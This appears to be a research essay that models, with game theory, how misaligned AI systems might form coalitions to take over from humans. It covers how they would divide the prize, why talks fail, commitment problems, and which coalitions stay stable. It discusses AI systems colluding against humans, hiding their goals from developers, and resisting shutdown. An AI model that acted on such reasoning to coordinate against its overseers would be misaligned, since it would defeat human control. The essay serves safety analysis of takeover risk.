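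Similar goals can leave AI systems with less to gain from trade. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob could probably each gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, because nobody can worship both gods at once. Two AI systems with similar training might be in Annie and Bob's position. If both wanted to fill the universe with computers but disagreed about which program to run, they would want the same stars, materials and perhaps locations.

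### Four hard cases

Some conflicts are harder to settle by giving each party a fraction of the prize. In these cases, it might help to hold a lottery, give each party its own territory to use as it likes, or compensate one party with a side payment.

| Difficulty | Lottery | Separate territories | Side payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposite goals | No help | No help | No help |
| One system objects to what another does with its share | Little help | Little help | Can work, in return for restraint |
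| Control that nobody can split | Works if the loser accepts the result | No help | Works if the loser values something else enough |
| Unequal patience | Misses the gain | Fixed territories miss the gain | Can work, as an early share in return for a later one |

**Opposite goals.** Suppose system A's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips and system B's is to minimize it. Let h be the value to A of leaving humans in charge, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the goals are exact opposites, the value to B is 1 − h. Any agreement, whether it uses a lottery, a division of territory or a payment, gives A some expected value q and gives B 1 − q. A gains only if q is greater than h, and B gains only if q is less than h, so they can't both gain.

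Some people have therefore proposed building AI systems with opposite goals, so that they would have no reason to collude. If a goal is written as a formula, adding a minus sign reverses it. But developers train goals into systems and can't specify them exactly, and critics argue that making two goals exactly opposite would require far better control over goals than anyone has. Goals that are only nearly opposite might not prevent collusion. Tomasik describes two value systems that disagree about one issue and agree about another. The one that cares more about the issue they agree on can give way on the other, and both gain. Two AI systems with opposed views on paperclips could do the same if, for example, both also wanted to avoid being shut down.

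**Objections to what a partner does with its share.** Separate territories work best when each system is indifferent to what happens in the other's. Suppose instead that each unit of the prize under B's control subtracts half as much value for A as a unit under A's control adds. A successful takeover that gives A a share s is then worth s − 0.5 × (1 − s) to A. To match its fallback of 0.2, A needs at least 5/9 of the prize, up from 1/3, and B still won't accept less than 1/3. If A objected twice as strongly to B's use of its territory, the only division both would accept would be two thirds for A and one third for B. If A objected more strongly than that, no division would be acceptable to both, and A would rather leave humans in charge than give B the share it requires.

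An even lottery gives A the same expected value as an even split here, 0.15 after allowing for failure, so it doesn't help. Offering B something in return for behaving differently might help. In an example from *Moral Trade*, Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he gives up meat because Victoria, who does, agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, which Paul cares about more than she does. Tomasik suggests that those who object to suffering in other parties' computations could give them stars and planets in return for using slightly less efficient methods that avoid it.

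In the numerical example, suppose B can avoid everything A objects to by giving up 5 per cent of the value of its territory. B then needs a little over 35 per cent of the prize, and A again needs only a third. They can agree on any share for A between a third and about 65 per cent, nearly the whole original range. A would have to be able to check what B was doing, since B could keep the 5 per cent by cheating.

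One system can also use another's objections to extort it. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care how animals are treated but knows that Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. A threat like this can leave Bob worse off than if he had never met her. If A expected B to behave like Alice, A might hide its objections, and then the two couldn't agree to the restraint that would have helped both.

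Some forms of power might be impossible to divide, so that one system would have to hold them. If a single defence network protected the whole territory, one system might need the final say over it. In an article on war, Fearon argued that an indivisible prize could in principle leave two states with no agreement that both preferred to fighting, although he thought side payments and links to other issues would usually create one. Powell later denied, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), that this could happen even in principle.

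Powell treats war as a lottery that destroys part of the prize. If A would win with probability p and fighting would destroy a fraction d of the prize, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Drawing lots with the same odds destroys nothing, so it is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. Both do better by drawing lots for any d above zero. This holds even for parties that like risk, because the draw offers the same gamble without the destruction. When A and B expected to fight over the prize, joining the coalition was worth 0.15 to each. An agreed coin flip raises that to 0.30, which makes the coalition worth joining.

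Once they have flipped the coin, the loser may decide to fight after all. Powell compares the draw to arbitration, which saves on legal costs only if the loser can't then take the case to court. He concludes that indivisibility is really a problem of commitment. Flipping the coin after the takeover would be riskier in one respect than flipping it beforehand, since both could by then contest the result. But if they flipped it beforehand, the loser would have no reason to help with the takeover unless it also got something else.

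The loser of the draw could receive a side payment. For example, the winner might control the defence network while the loser got most of the stars. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that such payments are simplest when both parties value some resource linearly and have enough of it. They can then choose the arrangement that creates the most total value and use the resource to divide that value. For AI systems, computing power or raw matter might serve as this resource. But the system controlling the defence network could later take the stars back, so a seemingly generous payment might be worth very little to the loser.

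Two AI systems that differ in patience can both do better than an even split if the less patient one takes its share of the prize first. Suppose the prize yields one unit of value every year forever. System A values each year's unit half as much as the previous year's, while system B values it 90 per cent as much. If we scale the whole stream to be worth 1 to each system, splitting every unit evenly or flipping a fair coin for the whole stream gives each an expected value of 0.5. If A instead gets everything for the first two years and B gets everything afterwards, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.81.

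*Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2024) reports experiments in which players made such trades when their patience differed sharply, with the impatient player getting the higher payoffs first. Even small differences helped players coordinate, because they suggested who should go first. The players had different discount rates in a repeated game, and nothing like the control of a territory was at stake.

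The plan is weak because after two years A has received its entire share and has no reason to hand over the rest. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, proved that many trades of this kind can't be sustained in equilibrium, however patient the players are, even though every player would do better under them than it could guarantee on its own. A and B could reduce the temptation by leaving A a small permanent share that it would lose if it cheated. But A would receive that share in years it hardly values, so the two would lose part of the gain from trading.

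## How the shares would be set and why talks could fail

Two systems that would gain from a coalition still have to agree on one of many possible divisions. To see how they might do it, we change the fallbacks of A and B. The takeover still has a 0.6 chance of success and both goals are linear, but staying within human-run arrangements is now worth 0.1 to A and 0.3 to B, perhaps because B's present work serves its goal better. A needs at least 1/6 of the prize to match its fallback and B needs at least 1/2, so A's share can be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. The collusive gain is still 0.2.

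### Rules for setting the shares

The simplest rule is equal division. It gives A half the prize, which is the most B would let it have, and leaves B with no more than its fallback.

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, takes the fallbacks into account. It multiplies the two parties' gains over their fallbacks and picks the division with the largest product. If A's share is s, the product is

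(0.6 × s − 0.1) × (0.6 × (1 − s) − 0.3).

The two factors always add up to 0.2, so their product is largest when both are 0.1. That happens when A gets 1/3 of the prize and B gets 2/3.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other got only its fallback. A and B could each gain at most 0.2, so each gains half of that, and A's share is again 1/3.

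The AI systems could also divide the prize by power, so that each one's share equals its chance of winning a fight between them. If A's chance is 1/4, A would get 1/4 of the prize.

| Rule | A's share | B's share | What the systems need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1/2 | 1/2 | What counts as the whole prize |
| Nash | 1/3 | 2/3 | Both fallbacks, the chance of success, and how each system values extra resources |
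| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/3 | 2/3 | The same, and the best deal each could hope for |
| Division by power | 1/4 | 3/4 | Who would win a fight |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same split here because both goals are linear. Suppose instead that both fallbacks are zero and A values a share at its square root. The Nash solution then gives A 1/3 of the prize, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives it about 38 per cent. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares the properties of such rules, and each of these two has an attractive property that the other lacks. Under the Nash solution, removing an option that nobody would have chosen never changes the outcome. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, an increase in what there is to divide never leaves a party worse off. So A and B could fully understand both rules and still have reasonable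 arguments for different ones.

Economists have also modelled the bargaining process. In the best-known model, two parties take turns to propose a division, and each refusal delays agreement. If they know each other's payoffs, are equally patient and can reply quickly, they settle at once, but the terms depend on what they receive while they talk. If A and B receive their fallbacks during the talks, they split the collusive gain evenly and A gets 1/3 of the prize. If they receive nothing during the talks and can get their fallbacks only by walking out, they split the whole prize evenly, so A gets 1/2, as long as neither would do better by leaving. The first case, which favours B, seems closer to the truth, since both systems would presumably keep working for humans while they conspired.

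### No common unit for different goals

Giving A and B equal gains, or choosing the division that creates the most total value, requires comparing a gain to A with a gain to B, and there is no neutral way to do that.

We set the value of the whole prize at 1 for each system only for convenience. If we set it at 10 for A instead, A's fallback becomes 1, and A behaves the same way because it still ranks every outcome and every gamble in the same order. But the division with equal gains now gives A about 20 per cent of the prize instead of 1/3, because each unit of the prize appears to do A ten times as much good. The total-value rule, by contrast, now favours A. Every division had the same total on the old scale, so the rule couldn't choose between them, but now the total is highest when A gets as much as B will accept.

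If A wants paperclips and B wants staples, they could count how many of each a division would produce, but they would still have to decide how many staples are worth a paperclip. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't require that decision. The Nash solution, for example, picks the division with the largest product of A's and B's gains. Multiplying A's values by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the same division is still chosen.

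These rules need each system's true fallback and attitude to risk, and both systems have reasons to misreport them. If A could convince B that its fallback was 0.2 instead of 0.1, the Nash solution would give A 5/12 of the prize instead of 1/3. In the square-root example, A would get half the prize instead of a third if it could convince B that its goal was linear.

### Different standards of fairness

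Suppose A insists on equal division and B insists on the Nash solution. A demands 1/2 of the prize and B demands 2/3, which add up to 7/6, so they have no deal. An even split is worth 0.3 to B, the same as no deal, so B loses nothing by refusing it. But A would gain 0.1 by accepting B's rule, so A has a good reason to give in.

A might refuse anyway. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives one reason: an agent that accepts any deal better than nothing invites others to offer it almost nothing. An AI system might acquire a fixed standard of fairness because such standards led to better results in training, or because it imitated people who had them. People's standards vary. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In experiments the article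 cites, Western students' average offers were usually 42 to 48 per cent, while averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when artificial agents learn different standards. In one of their games, two players each choose between two concerts. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. Bach has the higher total, Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, and a fair coin flip between the two gives the largest Nash product. The three rules that favor these outcomes are all impartial, meaning they would give the same answer if the players swapped places. In a symmetric game, impartial rules all support the same even-handed outcome, so they conflict only when the players' positions differ, as A's and B's now do.

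The agents trained separately and then played one another repeatedly. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, they usually cooperated with unfamiliar partners. In the asymmetric bargaining games, they did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners that followed the same rule and much worse with partners that followed a different one. Some agents had no explicit rule, but different training runs of the same method led them to favour different outcomes, and they often failed to coordinate when paired. In a coin-collecting game, some agents treated a partner's attempt at a fairer division as cheating and punished it.

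Stastny and colleagues improved coordination by building agents that accepted several rules and switched when they noticed a partner following a different one. In the concert game, two such agents failed to coordinate only if they had no acceptable rule in common. But a flexible agent always ended up following a stubborn partner's preferred rule, so each agent would rather be the stubborn one. The experiments show that learning to cooperate and learning to agree on terms are different skills, but they are weak evidence about systems that can talk, because the agents were small programs that knew each other's rewards and could not discuss the problem.

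More capable systems could try to agree on a rule first, but each rule favours one of them, so choosing the rule is itself a bargaining problem, and so is choosing a method for picking it. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore doubts that intelligence alone would solve the problem, and suggests that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to settle the Cuban missile crisis. It thinks advanced systems might reason together about what makes a rule fair and find one both could accept, but it sees no guarantee that training would produce such systems.

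The regress looks less serious for A and B if neither cares about fairness for its own sake. They then need only a number between 1/6 and 1/2 that each expects the other to accept, and they don't have to agree on which rule is correct. The cartels that based quotas on past sales reached agreement without a theory of fairness. Systems from one developer might also share bargaining habits, since they may have learned them in the same training, while systems from rival developers would have had less opportunity to adapt to each other.

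### Incompatible commitments

Talks can fail even when the parties agree about what is fair. Suppose both fallbacks are 0.2 again, so A and B have identical positions and an even split is the obvious choice. Each can either lock itself into demanding 60 per cent of the prize or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they split the prize evenly. If only one locks in, the other accepts 40 per cent. If both lock in, they cannot agree and the coalition does not form.

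| | B stays flexible | B demands 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.30 to each | 0.24 to A, 0.36 to B |
| **A demands 60%** | 0.36 to A, 0.24 to B | 0.20 to each |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A does best to make the demand if B is flexible, and to stay flexible if B has made the demand. If neither can predict the other, each might choose at random. They are in equilibrium when each makes the demand with probability 0.6, because then the other expects a payoff of 0.264 whichever option it picks. The coalition then fails to form 36 per cent of the time because both make the demand, even though both would have preferred an even split.

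A driver in Chicken can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which commits them to going straight, as long as the other driver has not done the same. The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) discusses the worry that AI systems would race to make such commitments. Being able to inspect each other could help, because a system could see its partner's commitment coming and avoid making an incompatible one. It could also encourage the race, because a commitment is only worth making if the partner can see it.

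A short delay in inspection may be enough to cause disaster. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs can each build a successor that is committed to demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and each takes some time to verify what the other has built. Both may lock in these incompatible demands before either learns what the other has done. They could add an escape clause that cancels the demand if the other AI has made an incompatible one. But an AI might leave the clause out, because a partner that knew about it could make a high demand and wait for the AI to back down.

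Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which a system threatens to hold out only against a partner that refuses a particular split. In the table, any split that gives each system between 44 and 56 per cent is better for both than the 0.264 they expect from choosing at random. The systems must still choose the same split, and Clifton acknowledges that the scheme would fail if they used different bargaining solutions or had slightly different estimates of the payoffs. Committing to a procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, might be more robust.

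### Safe Pareto improvements

Some researchers have looked for ways to make failed talks less harmful without first settling what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for people who appoint representatives to play a game and cannot predict how the representatives will play it.

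In one example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over which values to give a new AI system. One demands a 50 per cent say. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but add a clause committing it to fight for control without doomsday devices if the demands clash and the other agent has a matching clause. Both would then avoid the worst outcome without either lowering its demand or accepting the other's idea of fairness.

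A and B could split the prize evenly whenever both demand 60 per cent. Both would then always make that demand, so they would always split evenly, and each would get 0.30 instead of 0.264. But they would have to agree on the even split in advance. That may be easy when their positions are identical, but when their fallbacks are 0.1 and 0.3, they would face the original dispute again.

A safer change would improve the outcomes while keeping the strategic situation the same, so that neither system has a reason to bargain differently. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works out when this is possible. To keep the situation the same, it allows only changes that stretch or shift all of a player's payoffs by the same rule. In the table above, three of the four outcomes already add up to the maximum of 0.6, so neither system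 can gain in any of them unless the other loses. Because A's payoff is different in each of those three outcomes, any stretch or shift that improved A's payoff from a clash would also change at least one of them, leaving A or B worse off there. No improvement of this kind therefore exists, even if A and B can pay each other.

They could get around this with an outsider's help. A and B would promise to attempt the takeover even after a clash, but each would then take only 1/3 of the prize, worth 0.2, the same as no deal. The outsider would get the remaining third in return for an upfront payment. If a clash has a 36 per cent chance, a fair price for this claim is 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072. Half of that raises each system's expected value from 0.264 to 0.30, the same as a guaranteed even split. But A and B would have to find someone willing to buy a stake in their takeover, and a form of payment that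 both of them valued.

Even where safe improvements exist, the parties have to choose one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements more common and more valuable, but tended to make choosing among them harder, because the players could shift the gains between themselves.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their employers. One slot is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant holds out for its own employer's favourite slot,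 no meeting takes place and both employers get nothing. A program that renegotiates also starts with its employer's favourite slot, but if that fails, it accepts the third slot, provided the other program does the same.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, no player expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate this far. If all players are willing, each gets at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome it likes least. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that two parties can therefore avoid annihilation if each would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

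The guarantee is worth little to A and B. Before the takeover, the worst efficient deal that either would accept gives it only its fallback, which it can have without a deal. After the takeover, a fight with even odds that destroyed half the prize would leave each with a quarter of the prize on average. Surrender would leave it with nothing, so a guarantee of doing no worse than surrender does not rule out the fight. The guarantee would matter more if the two could destroy each other and everything they had won.

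The proof also assumes that the players choose their programs independently, can verify each other's commitments, and know each other's payoffs. If a clash would do less damage, each party may demand more, much as insured customers may take less care. Each will therefore join the scheme only if it can see that the other won't demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it is not confident, partly because a crude early commitment could close off the option.

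### Hidden strength and hidden goals

So far we have assumed that A and B know each other's fallbacks and their chances in a fight. Without that knowledge, they can miss a deal even if they have no dispute about fairness. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when some peaceful division would leave both better off, and argues that many familiar explanations don't answer this. For example, the absence of a world government explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they fail to find a settlement that both prefer.

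Misjudging each other's strength is not enough to explain why leaders go to war, since they could share what they know. But a state can get better terms by appearing stronger or more willing to fight than it is, so its rivals discount its claims, including the true ones. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states may break their promises. *War Is in the Error Term* replies that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. On that view, hidden information would make it possible for a coalition to fail, but we could not use it to predict when one would.

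Suppose A has a fallback of 0.1 and can make B a single offer. A knows that B's fallback is either 0.1 or 0.3, but not which. B will accept 1/6 of the prize if its fallback is 0.1, but needs 1/2 if its fallback is 0.3. A's options are as follows, where q is the probability that B's fallback is 0.3.

| A's offer to B | When B accepts | Expected value to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Always | 0.30 |
| 1/6 | Only if its fallback is 0.1 | 0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q |

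The low offer is better for A whenever q is below 1/2. If q is 0.3, the low offer is worth 0.38 to A, compared with 0.30 for the high offer. A therefore makes the low offer, and no coalition forms 30 per cent of the time, even though an even split would have been acceptable in every case. A knowingly accepts this risk in return for better terms when the talks succeed.

B can't solve this by telling A that its fallback is 0.3, because it would say the same if its fallback were 0.1. A second round of offers doesn't solve it either. If B expects A to soon raise a rejected offer to 1/2, it will reject 1/6 whatever its fallback is. A could avoid this by making B wait, but then a deal with the high-fallback B would come late, and the chance to act might have passed.

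A different procedure would work here, because both systems could agree to an even split. That is no longer true if they are unsure whether any deal would benefit them both. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation and are unsure whether they could gain from trading. They proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure the two trade whenever there is a gain, if both must join voluntarily and there is no outside subsidy. Each party has a reason to misstate its valuation in its own favor, and the payments needed to remove that reason would exceed the gains from trade.

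The theorem also applies to A and B if we treat shares of the prize as the price. Suppose each fallback is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.6, independently of the other. A deal is then possible half the time. Under the procedure with the highest expected gains, they agree only when the collusive gain is at least 0.15, which happens about 28 per cent of the time. They miss 44 per cent of the available deals but only 16 per cent of the available gains, because the missed deals have the smallest gains. Hidden fallbacks therefore obstruct marginal coalitions more than very profitable ones.

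Clifton cites a result by Fey and Ramsay (2011) about states that know the costs of war but not each other's strength. A settlement that always keeps the peace must be acceptable to each state even when that state is as strong as it could be, so such a settlement exists only if war is costly enough. The same reasoning explains why an even split works for A and B when each fallback could be 0.1 or 0.3. With a success probability of 0.6, a system with the higher fallback needs half the prize. If the probability were 0.5, it would need 60 per cent, and no fixed division could satisfy both systems in every case.

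Overconfidence can remove the bargaining range. In the model of war that Goldstein uses, each side compares a settlement with what it expects to win by fighting. If A thinks it would win with probability a, B thinks it would win with probability b, and the fight would destroy a fraction d of the prize, no division is acceptable to both when (a + b) × (1 − d) is more than 1. A fight that destroys half the prize leaves room for a deal even if each side is certain of victory. If it destroys only 1 per cent, there is no deal once each side puts its own chances at 51 per cent. Small errors of judgement therefore matter more if a war between AI systems would destroy little compared with the resources of a galaxy.

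### Whether AI systems could reveal more

Optimists about AI bargaining expect these problems to shrink. An AI system might examine its own goals and report them precisely enough for a formal rule such as the Nash solution. Two systems might also agree on who would win a fight by inspecting each other's code or running a simulation that both trusted. Proof would help both A and B in the one-offer example. If B could prove that its fallback was 0.3, A would offer it half the prize, or slightly more to give B a reason to provide the proof. If B offered no proof, A could then assume that B had the lower fallback.

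Sceptics reply that as AI systems become more capable, their ability to deceive may improve as fast as their ability to detect deception. Goldstein argues that the strength of AI systems is hard to measure because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, the systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations, and there are no earlier wars to go by. Goldstein adds that bluffing may work better than usual when there is so much uncertainty. These points concern a war between AI and humanity, but most would also apply between two AI systems. Clifton notes that AI systems lack the signals that people evolved, such as visible anger, which can make a threat believable.

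Two systems could also draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they started with different assumptions. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that these assumptions might depend on incidental features of training. It adds that further evidence might not remove the difference, since a partner's past behavior leaves open many possibilities for how it would act in a crisis. One system might then sincerely make a threat that the other was sure was a bluff.

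Misaligned systems would have particular trouble convincing each other of their real goals. A system that has deceived its developers has shown that it can pass inspection while hiding different goals, so a potential partner has less reason to trust an inspection of it. Disclosure would also be dangerous while humans were still in control. If system B gave system A convincing evidence of its real goals, A could pass that evidence to B's developers, and it would convince them too.

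## Whether the winners would keep the bargain

Suppose A and B agree on how to divide the gains before they act, and the takeover succeeds. As with a cartel, no court would enforce the agreement. This creates a commitment problem, in which a deal that all the parties prefer fails because one of them could later gain by breaking it.

An example from the AI safety debate imagines two countries, A and B. Both know that A would conquer B in a war with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with B submitting to A on nine of the ten faces. But, as with the coin flip over an indivisible prize, the loser can still fight. If A attacks whenever it loses the roll, its total chance of controlling B is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Expecting this, B would rather fight from the start if it values its independence at more than $10 trillion.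 If B would also fight after losing the roll, war would follow whatever the result. B could instead submit for certain in return for compensation, but A could later take the compensation back.

The same problem could stop two AI systems from forming a coalition. In the original example, each system needs at least 1/3 of the prize to join. Suppose A would win a later fight with probability 0.9, and the fight would destroy a tenth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the prize to A, so A will break any agreement that gives it less. That leaves at most 0.19 for B, so B stays out, even though both would gain from an even split if it held.

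With the same amount of destruction, the coalition is possible only if A's chance of winning the fight is at most 74 per cent. If the fight would destroy half the prize, even certain victory would give A no more than an even split does, so the split could hold. Equal strength also helps, but not if striking first gives a large advantage. If whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.8 and a tenth of the prize is lost, attacking first is worth 0.72 of the prize to either system, so neither can safely wait.

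In Fearon's repeated game, the threat of ending cooperation deters cheating, but that threat is weaker when cheating can eliminate the partner. A system could still worry about its reputation with others. Some AI safety writers also expect systems would generally prefer to work within a set of laws as long as no system held nearly all the power. But reputations may be hard to build. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that AI agents may receive little trust by default, because they can deceive and obfuscate, and whoever deploys them can easily create or delete them.

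### When one member grows faster

An AI system could outgrow its share, as Readymix outgrew its cement quota. Powell explains why this can cause a war even when neither side is uncertain about anything. Suppose A and B are equally strong now, but B's chance of winning a fight will soon rise to 70 per cent. If a fight destroys a tenth of the prize, A can expect 45 per cent of the prize by attacking now. Once B is stronger, it can expect 63 per cent by fighting and won't accept less, which leaves A at most 37 per cent. B would promise A 45 per cent to avoid a war, but A knows that B will later have a reason to take some of it back.

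B could offer A all of this year's output as compensation, but that is worth little to a system that cares about a very long future. For such patient parties, Powell's condition for war is r × (1 − d) > d, where r is the rise in B's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that a fight destroys.

| Fraction of the prize destroyed | Rise in B's chance that would make A attack now |
|---|---|
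| 1% | More than about 1 percentage point |
| 10% | More than about 11 percentage points |
| 30% | More than about 43 percentage points |
| 50% | No possible rise is large enough |

Slow growth can have the same effect if the parties are patient enough. Suppose B's strength grows by 10 per cent a year while A's stays the same, and each system's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. After 20 years, B would have an 87 per cent chance of winning a fight. If both discount the future by 1 per cent a year, B could receive nothing for 20 years, then fight, and still expect about 64 per cent of the prize's present value. Peace therefore offers A at most 36 per cent, less than the 45 per cent it expects from attacking immediately. If both instead discount it by 10 per cent a year, B gains nothing by waiting and A no longer has this reason to attack.

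AI systems that use their shares differently could grow at different rates. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI systems that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. In that model, the human share falls to a baseline or below if any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned. Coalition members might face similar pressure. One that turned its share into paperclips would lose ground to a partner that invested in more computing power. The paper also argues that humans are most likely to get a working commitment from AI while they still have leverage, because the AI may later be able to outthink the commitment's enforcement. By the same reasoning, a slower-growing coalition member would do best to secure a commitment before the takeover, while its partners still need it.

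The growing member could also give up some of its future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would let its rival's fears lead to war when it could limit its own weapons. In a two-period model, Chadefaux proves that war never occurs if the parties can bargain over the sources of power as well as the territory they want. States have made such bargains. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped ships it had built and others still under construction to end a naval race it was well placed to win. After Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, the first partition of Poland in 1772 restored the balance by giving Austria Polish territory.

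An AI system might not be able to give up an improvement in its algorithms, but it could offset the improvement by handing over computing power. This is difficult because computing power is both a source of strength and part of what the systems want. Chadefaux finds that war becomes possible again when the prize is itself a source of power and the rising party cares less about the future than the declining one does. The rising party would have to make large concessions now in return for later gains that it hardly values.

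### Coalitions that hold without promises

A coalition of three or more members can sometimes last even if no member trusts another. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models a group whose members each have a known amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half the total power can permanently expel the rest. The remaining members can then expel one another by the same rule, until no subgroup with enough power wants to continue. Members cannot make binding promises about shares or future expulsions. We can assume that the final members divide the prize in proportion to their power, although the results only require that each member does better when it holds a larger fraction of the coalition's power.

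A pair of AI systems cannot last unless they are exactly equal in power, because otherwise the stronger one has more than half of the pair's power and can expel the weaker. In a group of three with powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could expel the third.

| Pair that expels the third | Weaker partner's share now | Its share if the pair lasted | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1/4 | 3/7 | 4 expels 3 |
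| 3 and 5 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5 expels 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 5 expels 4 |

Suppose that any two of three AI systems could expel the third, but none could expel the other two alone. In each possible pair, the weaker system can see that its partner would expel it next, so it refuses to join, and all three stay together. Such a coalition is self-enforcing, meaning that no subgroup strong enough to expel the rest would itself be stable.

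If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the original three hold 12 of the total 22, so they can expel the newcomer, and they know that they will be stable afterwards. The newcomer can't find allies to prevent this, because it is stronger than any two of the others combined and would expel them next. So the most powerful member loses everything. But strength isn't always a disadvantage. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the only stable group of three is 4, 7 and 10, and it expels the weakest member.

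Acemoglu and his coauthors had dictatorships in mind, especially Stalin's Politburo, the highest ruling body of the Soviet Union. After Stalin died in 1953, Lavrentiy Beria became the country's most powerful politician and controlled the interior and state security ministries. His colleagues overthrew him within four months and later had him executed. The model can explain this. Five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 are stable together, but if the member with power 20 dies, the three weakest expel the member with power 10. However, this is weak evidence for the model, because it is a single case that the model was partly built to explain.

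The model is not about AI, but we can extend it by treating humans as one of the players. Suppose humans face the three AI systems with powers of 3, 4 and 5.

| Human power | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | Humans, 3 and 4 |
| 10 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 13 | Humans alone |

If humans have a power of 13, they are stronger than all three systems combined. At 10, they are stronger than any two but lose to all three, even though the systems distrust each other. At 2.5, the two weaker systems prefer humans to the strongest system (5) as a partner, because each would then get a larger share. I take little comfort from the last case, because it assumes that humans keep their power through the struggle and that their partners give them a share in proportion to it. The middle case is more worrying, because humans could be far stronger than any single AI system and still lose to a coalition that cannot enforce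 its members' promises.

Under majority rule, adding or removing any one member makes a self-enforcing coalition unstable. For example, if member 5 fails, member 4 expels member 3. If developers produce a new system and it joins, the coalition has to expel someone. When the members are nearly equal, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable, where each size is one more than twice the previous size. On this model, Yudkowsky's 20 cooperating superintelligences would expel five members, leaving a stable group of 15.

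Making expulsion harder doesn't necessarily help either. If a subgroup needs 58 per cent of the power to expel the rest, 4 can no longer expel 3, because it has only 57 per cent of their combined power. The two can now trust each other, and together they have just over 58 per cent of the original three's power, so they expel 5. Better ways for AI systems to make commitments could have a similar effect if only some members can trust each other, because those members may use that trust against the rest.

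### Whether one ruler is left

The economist Gordon Tullock took a bleaker view of power-sharing. He argued that juntas tend to shrink to one ruler and that stable divisions of power among equals are very rare. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, reach a similar conclusion by changing two assumptions in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. The stronger side in a fight no longer wins for certain, and any member can start a fight without first finding a majority. Attackers with combined power a beat defenders with combined power b with probability

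a^α / (a^α + b^α),

where a higher α makes strength more decisive.

In the earlier example, the systems have powers of 3, 4 and 5. If α is 2 and systems 4 and 5 attack system 3 together, they have a 90 per cent chance of winning. They then fight each other, and system 4 has a 39 per cent chance of winning that fight. Its overall chance of taking the whole prize is 35 per cent, compared with a peaceful share of 33 per cent. System 5's chance is 55 per cent, compared with a peaceful share of 42 per cent. Both therefore join the attack, although each knows it will have to fight the other next.

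When strength is more decisive, system 4 can force system 3 to help it. At an α of 8, system 3 would never agree in advance to attack system 5, because it would probably lose to system 4 afterwards. But if system 4 attacks anyway, system 3 is better off joining. If it stays out, it has to fight the winner, probably system 5, and has less than a 3 per cent chance of finishing with the prize. If it joins system 4, its chance is about 9 per cent. So it joins, and system 4 has an 85 per cent chance of ending up with everything. The fear that kept the three systems together in the earlier model no longer does so once one of them can start a war alone.

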